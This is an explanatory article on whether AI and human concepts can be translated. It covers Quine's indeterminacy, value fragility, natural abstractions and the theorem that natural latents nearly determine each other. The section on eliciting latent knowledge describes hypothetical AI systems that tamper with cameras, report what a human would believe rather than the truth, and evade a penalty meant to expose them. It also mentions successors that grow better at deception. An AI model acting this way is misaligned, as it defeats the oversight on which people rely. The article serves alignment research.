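# Whether small differences between near-equivalent abstractions undermine translation between AI and human concepts

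## Why two accurate models of the same world can use different concepts

An agent is anything that makes predictions and acts on them, such as a person or an AI system, and its ontology is the set of concepts it uses to describe the world. Ontology translation means expressing one agent's concepts in terms of another's. Two agents can predict the same events equally well and still have different ontologies. This worries some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because people state their wishes in human concepts and an AI may use different ones. Since 2023, a few theorists have proved that, under stated conditions, the concepts of two equally good predictors must nearly match. The proofs allow a small mismatch, and the dispute is over whether people can ignore it or whether it grows once an AI acts on its own version of a human concept.

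### Quine's rabbit

The best-known version of this problem comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. He imagined a translator among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker calls out "Gavagai". The translator writes down "rabbit", and later tests support her, since the speaker says yes to "Gavagai?" when a rabbit is in view and no when the animal is an owl. But a second translator could write "undetached rabbit-part" and pass the same tests, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one. Pointing at the ear and then the foot and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one would not settle which translation is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* recounts Quine's reply that the speaker's phrase for "is the same as" might itself mean "is part of the same rabbit as".

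Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, though he never denied that people translate well enough in practice. Noam Chomsky objected that this was only the familiar gap between evidence and theory, which is no reason to deny that there are facts about tables and trees. But that gap is enough to make it hard to match AI concepts to human ones, because several theories can fit the same evidence and two minds may settle on different ones.

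Some of these differences are trivial. Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, swapped the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physical theory. Taken literally, the new text contradicts the old one, yet anyone would say they differ only in vocabulary. He then asked whether our total theory of the world has rivals that no such reinterpretation of terms can reconcile with it, and left the question open. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, has since answered yes for a wide class of formal theories, namely all the consistent ones that postulate infinitely many theoretical entities and whose axioms a mechanical procedure could list. This result establishes that such rivals exist in logic, but not whether any actual mind would end up with one.

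In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from the same indeterminacy but point out how well translation works. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the candidate meanings before they hear it. Researchers find human-recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and engineers can merge different networks into one that works. If Quine is right, success at prediction cannot by itself explain this convergence. Wentworth and Lorell look for further conditions that would guarantee it.

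### What people ask an AI for

According to *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on AI alignment, people care about variables in their own model of the world, and hardly ever about raw sense data. For example, a person may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even though no observation will ever show whether this is true. An AI might try to learn what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. People will give lower rankings to worlds where pictures of mass graves reach the news, so the AI may learn that they prefer mass killings to go unreported. Adopting the human's entire model doesn't solve the problem, because that model predicts less accurately than the AI's own and some of its variables (the essay's example is the happiness of ghosts) may not correspond to anything real.

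A translation could serve two purposes, both of which appear in *Why Care About Natural Latents?*. The first is to report which of a neural network's activations stand for something humans can name, which helps people who study the network's internals. The second is to let a system act on human values. For that, the system has to pursue what a human concept refers to, so it must tie its own goals to the concept rather than only record what humans mean by it.

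### Two coins in a bag

Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Somebody draws a coin at random and flips it twice. The two results, X1 and X2, are the *observables*, the variables that both agents can predict. Alice knows about the bag, and her model includes the choice of coin as a *latent variable*, or latent, which she does not observe but which explains why the two results tend to agree. She assigns probability ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41 to two heads, the same to two tails, and 0.09 to each of the mixed results.

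Bob has never heard of the bag. He thinks the first flip is fair and the second repeats it 82% of the time, for whatever reason. His probabilities are also 0.41, 0.41, 0.09 and 0.09, so no bet on the flips could distinguish his model from Alice's. Translating Alice's coin into Bob's ontology means expressing it through something in his model, and the only candidate is the first flip.

*Conditional entropy*, written H(A|B), measures how good that translation is. It is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about A once one knows B:

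H(A|B) = −Σ p(a,b) log₂ p(a|b)

Before any flip, there is one bit of uncertainty about which coin it is, as with any fifty-fifty choice. After one flip, Alice can be 90% confident, which leaves 0.47 bits. If Bob's first flip completely determined Alice's coin, the remaining uncertainty would be zero. Bob's first flip is therefore a poor stand-in for Alice's coin, even though their predictions agree perfectly.

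*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q, over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]

If P is a fair coin and Q is one that lands heads 60% of the time, the divergence is 0.029 bits. The average runs over P, so events that are rare under P get little weight. If P gives some accident a chance of one in 1,000 and Q gives it one in 10,000, the divergence is only 0.002 bits, despite the tenfold disagreement.

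Wentworth and Lorell set two conditions for a latent. The first, *mediation*, is that the observables are independent of each other given the latent. Alice's coin meets this condition exactly. If the coin is heads-prone, the probability of two heads is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so once one knows which coin it is, the first flip gives no further information about the second. When mediation holds only approximately, the error is the KL divergence between the actual joint distribution and the one that independence would give. A model that left out the coin and treated the flips as independent would have an error of 0.32 bits.

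*Redundancy* requires each observable alone to determine the latent, and its error is the conditional entropy of the latent given that observable. Alice's coin doesn't meet this condition, because a single flip leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which coin it is. If X1 and X2 are instead two batches of ten flips of the same coin, either batch almost certainly identifies the coin, leaving 0.003 bits of uncertainty on average.

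A latent that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*, and one that satisfies them to within a small error, measured in bits, is an approximate natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. The temperature can be determined from any one chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the detailed states of well-separated chunks are roughly independent. Many sets of observables have no natural latent, not even an approximate one. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 essay, criticizes the literature for using too few examples and tying them too loosely to the mathematics. The criticism has some merit, since gases and coins are much simpler cases than a concept like happiness.

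The theory requires only that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about some part of the world and divide that part into X1 and X2 in the same way. They may differ about the rest. *Condensation and Relevance* points out that condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of how to divide a model into many latents, likewise starts from agreement on a few given variables.

### Relabelling, near-ties and unequal predictions

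Some differences between ontologies lose no information in translation. Alice may record a temperature in Celsius and Bob in Fahrenheit, but F = 1.8C + 32, so each number determines the other and the conditional entropy is zero in both directions. Quine's electrons and molecules are another example. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case for a family of neural networks that includes language models such as GPT-3. These networks turn each input and each possible output into a vector, a list of numbers, and give an output more probability the better its vector lines up with the input's. If two such networks assign exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, a linear transformation converts one network's internal vectors into the other's.

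Several different latents can fit the same distribution almost equally well. In the example with batches of ten flips, one is "which coin it was" and another is "which side came up more often in the first batch", counting a five–five split as heads. Both satisfy mediation and redundancy to within about a hundredth of a bit, but they disagree about once in every 1,100 draws, so neither is just a relabeling of the other. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that two latents of this kind nearly determine each other, and the disagreement that remains is *residual non-uniqueness*.

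All of this assumes that the two agents make identical predictions, which real agents seldom do. If Bob believes in the same bag as Alice but puts the coins at 89% and 11%, the KL divergence between their forecasts for two flips is 0.0012 bits, and his coin clearly corresponds to hers. Such an easy match isn't guaranteed in general. A participant in the discussion under the forum version of *Natural Latents* acknowledges that the theorems "aren't always robust to approximation" when the agents agree only approximately on the observables.

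Nielsen and colleagues prove that two networks of the type they study can give nearly identical probabilities without having similar internal representations. They start with a network that gives one label the highest probability for each input. They build a second by shuffling the label vectors among the labels and moving each cluster of input vectors along with its label, so that both networks still rank the same label first for every input. The two differ only in how they divide the remaining probability among the other labels. Lengthening the label vectors shrinks that remainder, and with it the KL divergence between the networks, towards zero. This lengthening doesn't change the input vectors, and for a suitable shuffle no linear transformation maps one network's input vectors to the other's.

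The disagreement is about near-ties between latents and about agents whose predictions differ slightly. Nobody in the debate worries about differences like the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit, as long as the conversion formula is known.

### When a mismatch counts as small

The claim that the remaining mismatch is harmless leaves several things unspecified, and people can make different assumptions about them without noticing.

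How far apart two models' representations are depends on how the difference is measured. In the construction by Nielsen and colleagues, the two networks' internal vectors are far apart if only linear translation is allowed. But a non-linear map still connects them, so conditional entropy would show no loss. Someone who can use a complicated translator loses nothing, while someone who relies on a simple one may be badly wrong. The measure used to compare predictions matters as much. Nielsen and colleagues replace KL divergence with a distance based on how log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels, so that improbable labels still count. Models that are close under this distance do have similar representations.

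Bits are also averages, so they depend on which situations are included. Of the 0.003 bits of uncertainty that remain about Alice's coin after ten flips, more than half comes from batches that split five–five. These occur about once in 670 batches and leave a full bit of uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell work through a larger, similar case. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, which side came up more often), and then repeats the process. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. Most of that comes from coins whose chance of heads is within about 0.03 of one half, where the uncertainty is close to a full bit. If all coins were almost exactly fair, the second batch would give Carol almost no information about the first median, even though neither concept had changed. Such a change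 between the situations where agents learned or matched their concepts and those where they use them is called a *distribution shift*.

How much an error matters also depends on how the translation is used. An error once in 1,100 draws may be acceptable in a report on which coin came out of the bag. But someone who searches 1,000 draws for a case where the majority side and the coin disagree will more likely than not find one. If an AI selects the outcomes that score best on its own version of a concept, and the cases where that version differs from the human one happen to score well, it will find those cases far more often than chance would, even though it is not searching for disagreements as such.

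## Early arguments over whether approximately shared concepts are enough, 2009 to 2022

In *Value is Fragile*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) argued that a mind could have almost all human values and still produce a future worth almost nothing. He was answering people who were content to leave the future unguided because alien minds might find value in their own goals. He expected such a future to be dull, unlike the strange civilisations those people imagined.

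Yudkowsky imagined a mind that has nearly every human value but lacks boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another mind might want the feelings that people enjoy without caring whether they reflect anything real, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. He also imagined a mind that makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience and so can't enjoy them, though he said he didn't know whether such a mind is possible.

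His argument has three premises:

1. Human value has several components, and some of them are such that losing just one removes almost all the value of the future.
2. A mind that lacks such a component will not acquire it later, because nothing in the mind wants it.
3. The mind is powerful enough to shape the whole future around the values it does have.

So a mind can share nearly all the components of human values and still produce a future with almost no value.

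Yudkowsky argued that most minds that maximise some quantity would explore only as long as exploring was worthwhile, then repeat the best option they had found. People want novelty for its own sake because evolution happened to build them that way. He was answering the possible objection that boredom is useful to any mind, since a mind that only repeats itself never learns.

The premise about components concerns where a mismatch occurs much more than how large it is. Yudkowsky accepted that many losses would leave most of the value intact, and wrote of values "disturbed in the wrong dimension". He gave no formula, but a simple one shows the difference. Suppose ten components each have a score from 0 to 1, and the value of the future is their product. If every component falls to 0.9, the value is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If nine components stay at 1 and one falls to 0, the average score is still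 0.9 but the value is zero. If value were instead the average of the ten scores, both futures would be worth 0.9 and neither loss would be a disaster. The cases of boredom and fake discoveries are reasons to think value is closer to a product, but they depend entirely on what readers find worthless.

### Whether fragility needs a strong optimiser

A mind with slightly wrong values does little harm if it can change little. Suppose the ten components compete for a fixed budget, and value is the product of their shares, scaled so that an equal split is worth 1. An AI cares about nine of the components and ignores one. With the same wrong goal, it lowers the value of the future to 0.994 if it can move only a tenth of the ignored component's share to the other nine, to 0.81 if it can move half, and to zero if it can move everything. One early reader of Yudkowsky's essay accepted that relentlessly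 optimising for an imprecise goal would give a dull universe, but thought that this could happen only if a single AI gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over everything else.

The example also assumes that the components compete. In the discussion of *On the fragility of values*, a later essay, one participant pointed out that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it. If novelty were similarly a by-product of whatever the AI pursued, leaving it out of the AI's goals would do no harm.

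The essay itself makes a different point, that values are fragile while someone is trying to define them but fairly robust afterwards. Let U be the correct measure of value, and let an AI maximise U + W, where W is some other goal that is always worth between 0 and 1. Call the AI's choice *a* and the best possible outcome *b*. The AI chose *a*, so

U(a) + W(a) ≥ U(b) + W(b)

and therefore

U(b) − U(a) ≤ W(a) − W(b) ≤ 1

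However hard the AI optimises, the loss is at most one unit, which is small change if U runs into the thousands.

This works because W is small in every possible outcome. Leaving out boredom is a different kind of error, because it makes little difference in ordinary outcomes but an enormous difference in those where somebody replays one experience for ever. An average over ordinary situations, such as conditional entropy, could be tiny for both errors. Approximation alone therefore doesn't make value fragile. The error also has to be large in some outcome that the AI is both able and inclined to bring about.

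Many people in AI alignment nevertheless assumed by default that small errors in approximating human values would matter. Abram Demski's 2021 sequel to *The Pointers Problem* cited Goodhart's law as an argument that an approximation of human values is almost never good enough. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises for it.

### Why different minds might form the same concepts

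John Wentworth (2020) suggested in *Alignment By Default* that AI systems might learn many human concepts without anyone having to specify them. He began with a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It could predict anything their values lead them to do, but somebody would still have to work out where in the simulation those values are. Similarly, a simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain trees, but the trees wouldn't be labelled. Predictive power isn't enough to pick out a concept, yet neural networks trained to predict often represent trees in some simple way.

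Wentworth's explanation was that useful concepts summarise whatever information about an object matters far away from it. The exact positions of the molecules in a tree make no predictable difference to someone across a field, because the motion of the air in between obscures their effects. In a toy example, one bit of detail passes through a series of steps, each with a 10% chance of flipping it. An observer has 0.53 bits of information about the original after one step, but only 0.008 after ten. A fact that many parts of the world record independently, such as the tree's species, is much less likely to be lost.

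He concluded that different minds should end up with similar concepts, a claim known as the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. He argued, roughly, that noise destroys most of the information about an object before it reaches anything far away. Real minds can't store and pass around every molecular detail, so those that predict well will keep mainly the information that survives. Because what survives depends on the world rather than the observer, these minds should keep much the same information.

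These premises leave open how similar the resulting concepts must be. Wentworth required only that a natural abstraction not be too sensitive to what counts as "far away". Two minds that set that distance differently will keep slightly different information about the same tree, since the pattern of the bark matters to an insect on the trunk but not to a person across the field. A commenter on the essay added that concepts depend on the learner as well as the world. Human brains and image-recognition networks are both biased towards patterns that recur and are localised in space and time, which is why neither tends to form the concept "head or thumb but no other body part". The commenter thought naturalness was a matter of degree, since people can form that concept if they try.

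The speed at which people learn words is another reason to expect convergence. The same commenter observed that if a stranger who doesn't share your language points at one power outlet and then another, you will take her to mean power outlets and not "places to keep a screwdriver away from". You couldn't do this if every grouping were equally plausible. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to divide 100 objects into those a word covers and those it doesn't, so a learner who thought them all equally likely would have to ask about every object. A learner who considers only 1,000 groupings needs about ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

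Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, gave a more general version of the argument in her review of the essay. An AI sees many unlabelled observations but only a few labels. Once it has a good model of the observations, the number of labels it needs to learn a concept depends on how complex the concept is to express using that model. The concept may be far simpler to express that way than in terms of raw data. Kosoy was confident that someone could make this rigorous, but pointed out that the AI would still need some labels and some account of how they relate to human values.

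Fast word learning is good evidence that people share a short list of candidate concepts. It is weaker evidence that AI shares that list, because people's similar brains may explain why they share it. It also doesn't show that any two people have exactly the same concept. A learner who sees a few examples of trees can rule out "green thing" as the meaning of "tree", but can't rule out a concept that differs from "tree" only over bonsai or large shrubs. Two speakers can differ over such cases for years without noticing, as Quine's two translators could.

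### From shared concepts to shared values

*Alignment By Default* then describes how a shared concept might become a shared goal. Developers first train a system to predict the world, and in doing so it forms a simple internal representation of human values. They then train it further on data about what people want. These data are only a proxy for human values, since they also reflect people's mistakes and quirks of the collection process. But the system already has a model of human values, and using that model as what Wentworth calls a proxy for the proxy may be the easiest way to fit the data.

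For this to work, the data must be good enough to point to human values but noisy enough that the system never learns to predict the data-collection process. Wentworth conceded that there might be no level of data quality that meets both conditions. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would represent human values in a simple way and, if they did, a 10–20% chance that the rest of the plan would succeed. He put the overall chance of success at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long run.

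Wentworth was therefore optimistic about concepts but much less so about the outcome. He also did not think that roughly correct values would be enough. He warned that if an AI designs its own successors, imperfect alignment could get worse with each generation. For example, a system that tries to look helpful would design a successor even better at deceiving people. The attraction of his plan was that the AI would pursue a "basically-correct" model of human values, whereas other methods could at best approximate those values.

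He later complained that almost everyone he had talked to about the essay had missed the distinction between human values and their inputs, such as trees, cars and other people. He was fairly confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, but much less confident about the values, which vary between cultures far more than the concept of a tree does.

This concession doesn't affect most of Yudkowsky's argument. An AI might have exactly the human concept of boredom, use it to predict when people will leave a lecture, and give it no weight in its own decisions. Translating the inputs accurately removes one source of error, but the AI still has to learn how people weigh them against each other, and Yudkowsky thought the disaster would come from getting this wrong.

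Three months after *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth described a difficulty with the inputs as well in *The Pointers Problem*, calling it the main conceptual barrier to alignment. He asked which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latents in a human's model, and what it means for them to correspond. Human values depend on those latents, so an AI with a more accurate model may have no variables that match what some of those values are about.

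The problem here is whether any translation exists, which has to be settled before the size or location of an error matters. Wentworth thought the answer would vary by concept. "Tree" probably has a counterpart in any good model, because even an alien could notice that examining one tree tells you something about other trees, but "ghost" probably has none. He also suggested that some of what an AI could do may not fit into the human's model at all, much as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one.

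Kosoy replied that a person doesn't have a fixed model of the world, and so treats any current model as a starting point to refine. In her proposal, each more detailed hypothesis comes with a map, ι, from its states back to the states of the original model. A detailed state s gets the reward r(ι(s)), where r is the person's reward function on the original states. Someone who values trees can learn about cells without changing what she values, as long as every arrangement of cells maps to "tree" or "no tree". This explains how someone can keep the same values when their model changes, but it doesn't determine which map to use. Two maps could classify every healthy tree the same way but differ on a stump that has begun to sprout.

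### Two reporters that agree on every training example

The most precise early version of the sceptical case was the Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). It describes a hypothetical AI that predicts what cameras and other sensors will record, and a planning algorithm that searches for actions whose predicted recordings look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so that the recordings look good whatever is really happening. The predictor may contain the information that the cameras are compromised, and the problem is to get it to report it.

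The usual illustration is a diamond in a vault. Developers train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's internal state. People supply the correct answers for situations simple enough for them to understand. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the same organisation, contrasts two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* maps the latents in the AI's model to the corresponding latents in the human's model and uses them to answer. The *human simulator* translates only the observations, then predicts what a person who saw them would conclude.

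Both reporters answer yes if the diamond is there and no if it is visibly gone. But if a thief has taken it and left the cameras showing a diamond, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. People can't label such cases correctly from the recording alone, so the reliable training examples don't include any.

People can label only situations they understand. The two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, give the same answers in all of those situations, and training selects reporters by those answers, so it can't be relied on to produce the direct translator. This doesn't mean that training will produce the human simulator. The researchers wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they counted a method as a failure if it could plausibly produce the wrong reporter.

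On the training data, the reporters' answers match exactly. On a wider range of recordings, the mismatch could still look negligible. Suppose the diamond is present in about half of all recordings, and that in one recording in 10,000 it is gone but appears to be there. Given the human simulator's answer, the average uncertainty about the direct translator's answer is then about 0.0014 bits. But a planner that chooses actions by the human simulator's answer will tamper with the cameras whenever that is the surest way to get a yes, and so will produce the very cases in which the reporters disagree.

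Developers could try to discourage human simulators by penalising whatever distinguishes them. A human simulator ignores much of what the predictor knows, so its answers should vary less with the predictor's internal state, and developers could reward reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A human simulator could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that a person would consider consistent with the recording. Its answers would then vary by any desired amount without becoming more truthful. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, this trick is also simpler and faster than translating.

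Wentworth had seen the same danger in 2020, when he worried that a system might learn to predict the data-collection process instead of using its model of human values. The two sides disagreed over whether direct translation or imitating a person would be easier for the system to learn. If "the diamond is in the vault" is a natural abstraction, the predictor probably represents it in some simple way, and the direct translator only has to find that representation. If the AI's model is very unlike the human one, translating may take far more work than imitating a person. The Alignment Research Center announced the work in *ARC's first technical report*, which describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model and the human one.

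### Soares's objections to the early mathematics

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned Wentworth at length about the mathematics behind natural abstractions. Soares had hoped for something similar himself. His example was predicting the velocity of a single particle in a box of gas after a long time. A being with perfect knowledge of the starting positions and unlimited computing power could calculate it. Any lesser mind, even a superintelligence, can do no better than a probability distribution that depends on the average energy, so it would need the concept of energy or something equivalent. Soares wanted to know how far this reasoning extends to messier things, such as windows. He published a critical review in 2023, more than a year after these conversations.

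He concluded that Wentworth's theorem didn't extend to them at all. The theorem concerns the facts about an infinite collection of variables that never change as you repeatedly pick a variable and redraw it at random, given the values of all the others. Wentworth claimed that once you know those facts, no other finite summary of the collection adds information about variables far enough down the list.

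The bag with two coins shows why it matters that the collection is infinite. If someone flips one of the coins infinitely often, the results reveal which coin it is, and redrawing them one at a time never changes this. With only 1,000 flips, either coin could produce any sequence, so redrawing will eventually turn a sequence that is mostly heads into one that is mostly tails, though this may take an extremely long time. Strictly speaking, nothing is preserved, so the theorem no longer identifies the coin, although anyone looking at the 1,000 flips could. Soares constructed an example in which the infinite case was not the limit of the finite ones, and Wentworth agreed that this could happen. Since the world contains finitely many windows, Soares didn't see how the theorem could apply to them.

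Soares's other main objection was that Wentworth assumed the existence of short summaries instead of explaining it. For a coin of unknown bias, the number of heads in a batch of flips contains everything the batch can tell you about the bias. Wentworth relied on a generalisation of a classical theorem in statistics, which describes the form that probability distributions must take when such a short summary exists. Soares replied that an unknown quantity can be simple even if the evidence about it has no short summary. The centre of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is a single number, but no summary of fixed length keeps everything that a growing sample reveals about it. Wentworth admitted that this was a large gap in his theorems.

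Soares still thought the research was worth pursuing and that someone could probably repair the theorem. But he guessed that any definition loose enough to include windows would also include a great many other abstractions, and that which ones a mind used would depend heavily on its architecture, training and objectives. If he is right, two minds could both use natural abstractions but different ones. So he was less hopeful than Wentworth that natural abstractions would yield a workable description of human values.

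In the discussion that followed, one colleague said he had never felt misled, because Wentworth had always described the mathematics as preliminary. Soares acknowledged those caveats but maintained that Wentworth had oversold his results. Wentworth replied that the conversations took place when his confidence in the mathematics was at a peak, and that he had "definitely underestimated the difficulty of extending the results to finite approximations".

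## The theorem that natural latents nearly determine each other, 2023 to 2025

Earlier in March 2023, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan had reviewed the same body of work in *Natural Abstractions* and written out full proofs of two theorems that Wentworth had only sketched. They found the general idea plausible but advised readers not to treat the theorems as much evidence for it. Like Soares, they objected that the theorems described infinite limits. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but in another galaxy noise has erased all trace of it, so a theorem about what survives at infinite distance leaves out the gear, along with most things that people have words for.

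They also pointed out that the results depend on how one divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of some point. Each particle's position then reveals which side both are on. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. According to Jenner and colleagues, the two variables in that description no longer repeat any information.

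Wentworth agreed about the limits and said he was already working on finite approximations. He was less worried about the choice of variables, because causes act locally, which makes some ways of dividing up the world much more sensible than others. The critics weren't convinced, since a centre of mass also seems a sensible thing to track.

By the end of 2023, Wentworth and Lorell had published *Natural Latents: The Math*, whose main theorems cover finite systems and bound the error. Its version of redundancy was weaker than the one in use now. It required only that you could ignore any one observable without losing information about the latent, and it let a latent include irrelevant noise. The bias of a coin would qualify, but so would the bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on a particular day in 2033. In June 2024 they added a proof that two natural latents nearly determine each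 other if the observables nearly determine both. A July 2024 essay, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, assumed from the start that the observables nearly determine the latent, which made the proofs shorter and the bounds tighter. The September 2025 paper makes the same assumption and leaves aside whether a noisy latent always has a noise-free substitute.

### What the theorem assumes about Alice and Bob

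Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of X1 and X2. (A counterexample from 2024 shows that nearly the same probabilities are not always enough.) Each has a latent that mediates between X1 and X2. Bob's can be any latent that does this, from a single number to a complete record of every molecule in the room. Alice wants to know when she can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever one he has.

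Conditional entropy can measure this only if there is a joint distribution over both latents, but neither agent's model contains the other's latent. In a March 2025 draft, Wentworth and Lorell dealt with this by assuming that the two latents are independent given the observables X1 and X2. The later paper doesn't need this assumption, because if X1 alone fixes Alice's latent, there is only one way to add her latent to Bob's model.

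### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

Wentworth and Lorell picture the mediating latent, M, as a pipe between the observables X1 and X2. Both observables contain the redundant latent, R, and information can get from one to the other only through the pipe, so R must have gone through M.

The proof of the exact case is short. Because R is redundant, one can compute it from X1 by some rule f or from X2 by some rule g, and the two results always agree. X1 and X2 are independent given M, so f(X1) and g(X2) are too. But two variables that are always equal can be independent only if they never vary, since otherwise learning one would tell you the other. So each value of M allows only one value of R, which means that M determines R.

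The approximate case needs one more quantity. The mutual information I(A;B|C) is the number of bits that A reveals about B when C is already known. The mediation error is I(X1;X2|M), which is the same number as the KL divergence that defines it. The uncertainty about R given M splits into the part that X1 would remove and the part that would remain:

H(R|M) = I(R;X1|M) + H(R|M,X1)

The last term is at most H(R|X1), because knowing M as well as X1 can't add uncertainty on average. To bound the other term, suppose X1 has to inform us about X2 as well as R, which can only increase the information:

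I(R;X1|M) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + I(R;X1|M,X2)

The final term here is at most H(R|X2), since X1 can't remove more uncertainty about R than remains once X2 is known. Putting these together gives

H(R|M) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + H(R|X1) + H(R|X2)

If ε_med is the mediation error and each observable leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about R, the bound is

H(R|M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell reach the same bound with diagrams. They start with a diagram in which M is the only link between X1 and X2, then attach a copy of R to each observable. Each copy adds its redundancy error to the total. Deleting the observables leaves two copies of R connected only through M, and the error of that diagram is H(R|M). The proof requires neither infinitely many observables nor a short summary of the data, the two assumptions that had troubled Soares.

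### Two natural latents

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so if Alice and Bob each have one, the theorem applies in both directions and each latent nearly determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell call such latents approximately isomorphic. The bound for translating one latent into the other uses the mediation error of the first and the redundancy error of the second.

The two latents in the bag example are which coin it was and which side came up more often in the first ten flips. If one keeps the errors of the two batches separate, the theorem limits the uncertainty about either latent, given the other, to about 0.012 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.010 bits in each direction, only slightly below the bound.

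The guarantee is weaker if only Alice's latent is natural. Hers might be the temperature of a gas and Bob's its full microscopic state. The temperature can be worked out from the microscopic state, but the positions of the molecules can't be worked out from the temperature. A review posted under Wentworth and Lorell's 2023 essay gives the example of a mind with so much computing power that it drops the concept "tree" and keeps a complete list of types of tree. The mind still has the information, but nobody looking inside it would find a variable that stands for "tree".

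A natural latent is therefore also the smallest possible mediator, since every other mediator determines it, and the largest possible redundant variable, since it determines all the others. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, only as an intuition, that this is why different minds might converge on the same concepts. A system that predicts X2 from X1 through a narrow channel benefits from sending little more than the natural latent, and a system that must cope with losing any one input benefits from tracking what all the inputs share. Jenner and colleagues had noted in 2023 that there was no theorem showing that learning systems would acquire the same abstractions. The 2025 paper doesn't provide one either, because its theorem assumes that the minds already have the right kind of latent.

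### Why no other latent gives the guarantee

Conversely, if Alice's latent mediates and every latent Bob could use would determine it, then it must be natural.

The proof considers two difficult choices for Bob's latent. Bob can use X1 as his latent, because X1 and X2 are trivially independent given X1. For Alice's latent to be translatable even then, X1 must determine it. Bob could also use X2, so X2 must determine Alice's latent too, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

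The Bob who had never heard of the bag was an agent of this kind, since his latent was the first flip. Alice's coin didn't translate into his model because it was not redundant across single flips.

The assumption that Alice's latent mediates is necessary because without it she could choose a constant, which every latent trivially determines. In the approximate case, suppose Alice wants at most ε bits of uncertainty about her latent given Bob's, whichever latent he uses. Her redundancy error then can't exceed ε, because Bob might use X1 or X2 as his latent. An error of at most half that bound, ε/2, is sufficient if Bob's latent mediates exactly.

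The converse concerns what Alice can guarantee before she knows anything about Bob's model. If her latent isn't natural, Bob may still happen to have the same one, but she can't count on it. Wentworth and Lorell compare her to a scientist who wants today's concepts to carry over into future theories, much as Newtonian gravity survives as a limiting case of general relativity.

### Carol's coin

Carol's two batches of 1,000 coin flips show how the errors combine. Let M be the coin's bias and R the median of the first batch. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines R exactly, while the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it.

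To get that figure, Wentworth and Lorell's program goes through all 1,001 possible numbers of heads in the second batch, which are equally likely if every bias is, and averages the uncertainty about the first median. That uncertainty falls quickly as the second batch becomes less evenly split:

| Heads in the second batch | Uncertainty about the first median (bits) |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 |
| 520 | 0.7 |
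| 530 | 0.4 |
| 550 | 0.1 |
| 600 | less than 0.001 |

Batches with 470 to 530 heads make up 6% of the total but account for about 80% of the uncertainty. Those with 450 to 550 heads make up 10% and account for about 97%.

Wentworth and Lorell count the larger redundancy error twice in the theorem, so they get a bound of 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, on the uncertainty about the median given the bias. They leave it to the reader to show that half of this is enough. The first batch contributes no error, so counting each redundancy error once gives a bound of 0.058 bits. The true uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

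Carol's median is redundant, but it isn't a natural latent. Knowing only that a coin came up mostly heads doesn't make the two batches independent, because 900 heads in the first batch still suggests about 900 in the second. So the theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias can nearly always work out the median, but knowing the median isn't enough to work out the bias.

### Why it helps to group observables

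The bound has two redundancy terms because there are two observables. The 2023 essay also covers any number of observables, using the weaker kind of redundancy, and its proof adds an error for each one. If 1,000 rolls of a die each contributed 0.001 bits, the total error would be a full bit, which is too much for a yes-or-no concept. Wentworth and Lorell themselves called this bound "somewhat unimpressive".

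They recommend grouping the observables, for example by treating the first 500 rolls as X1 and the other 500 as X2. Take twenty flips of the coin from the bag. If X1 and X2 are single flips, each leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin and the bound is 0.94 bits, which is nearly useless because the choice between two coins is only one bit. If X1 and X2 are instead batches of ten from the same twenty flips, the bound is about 0.006 bits.

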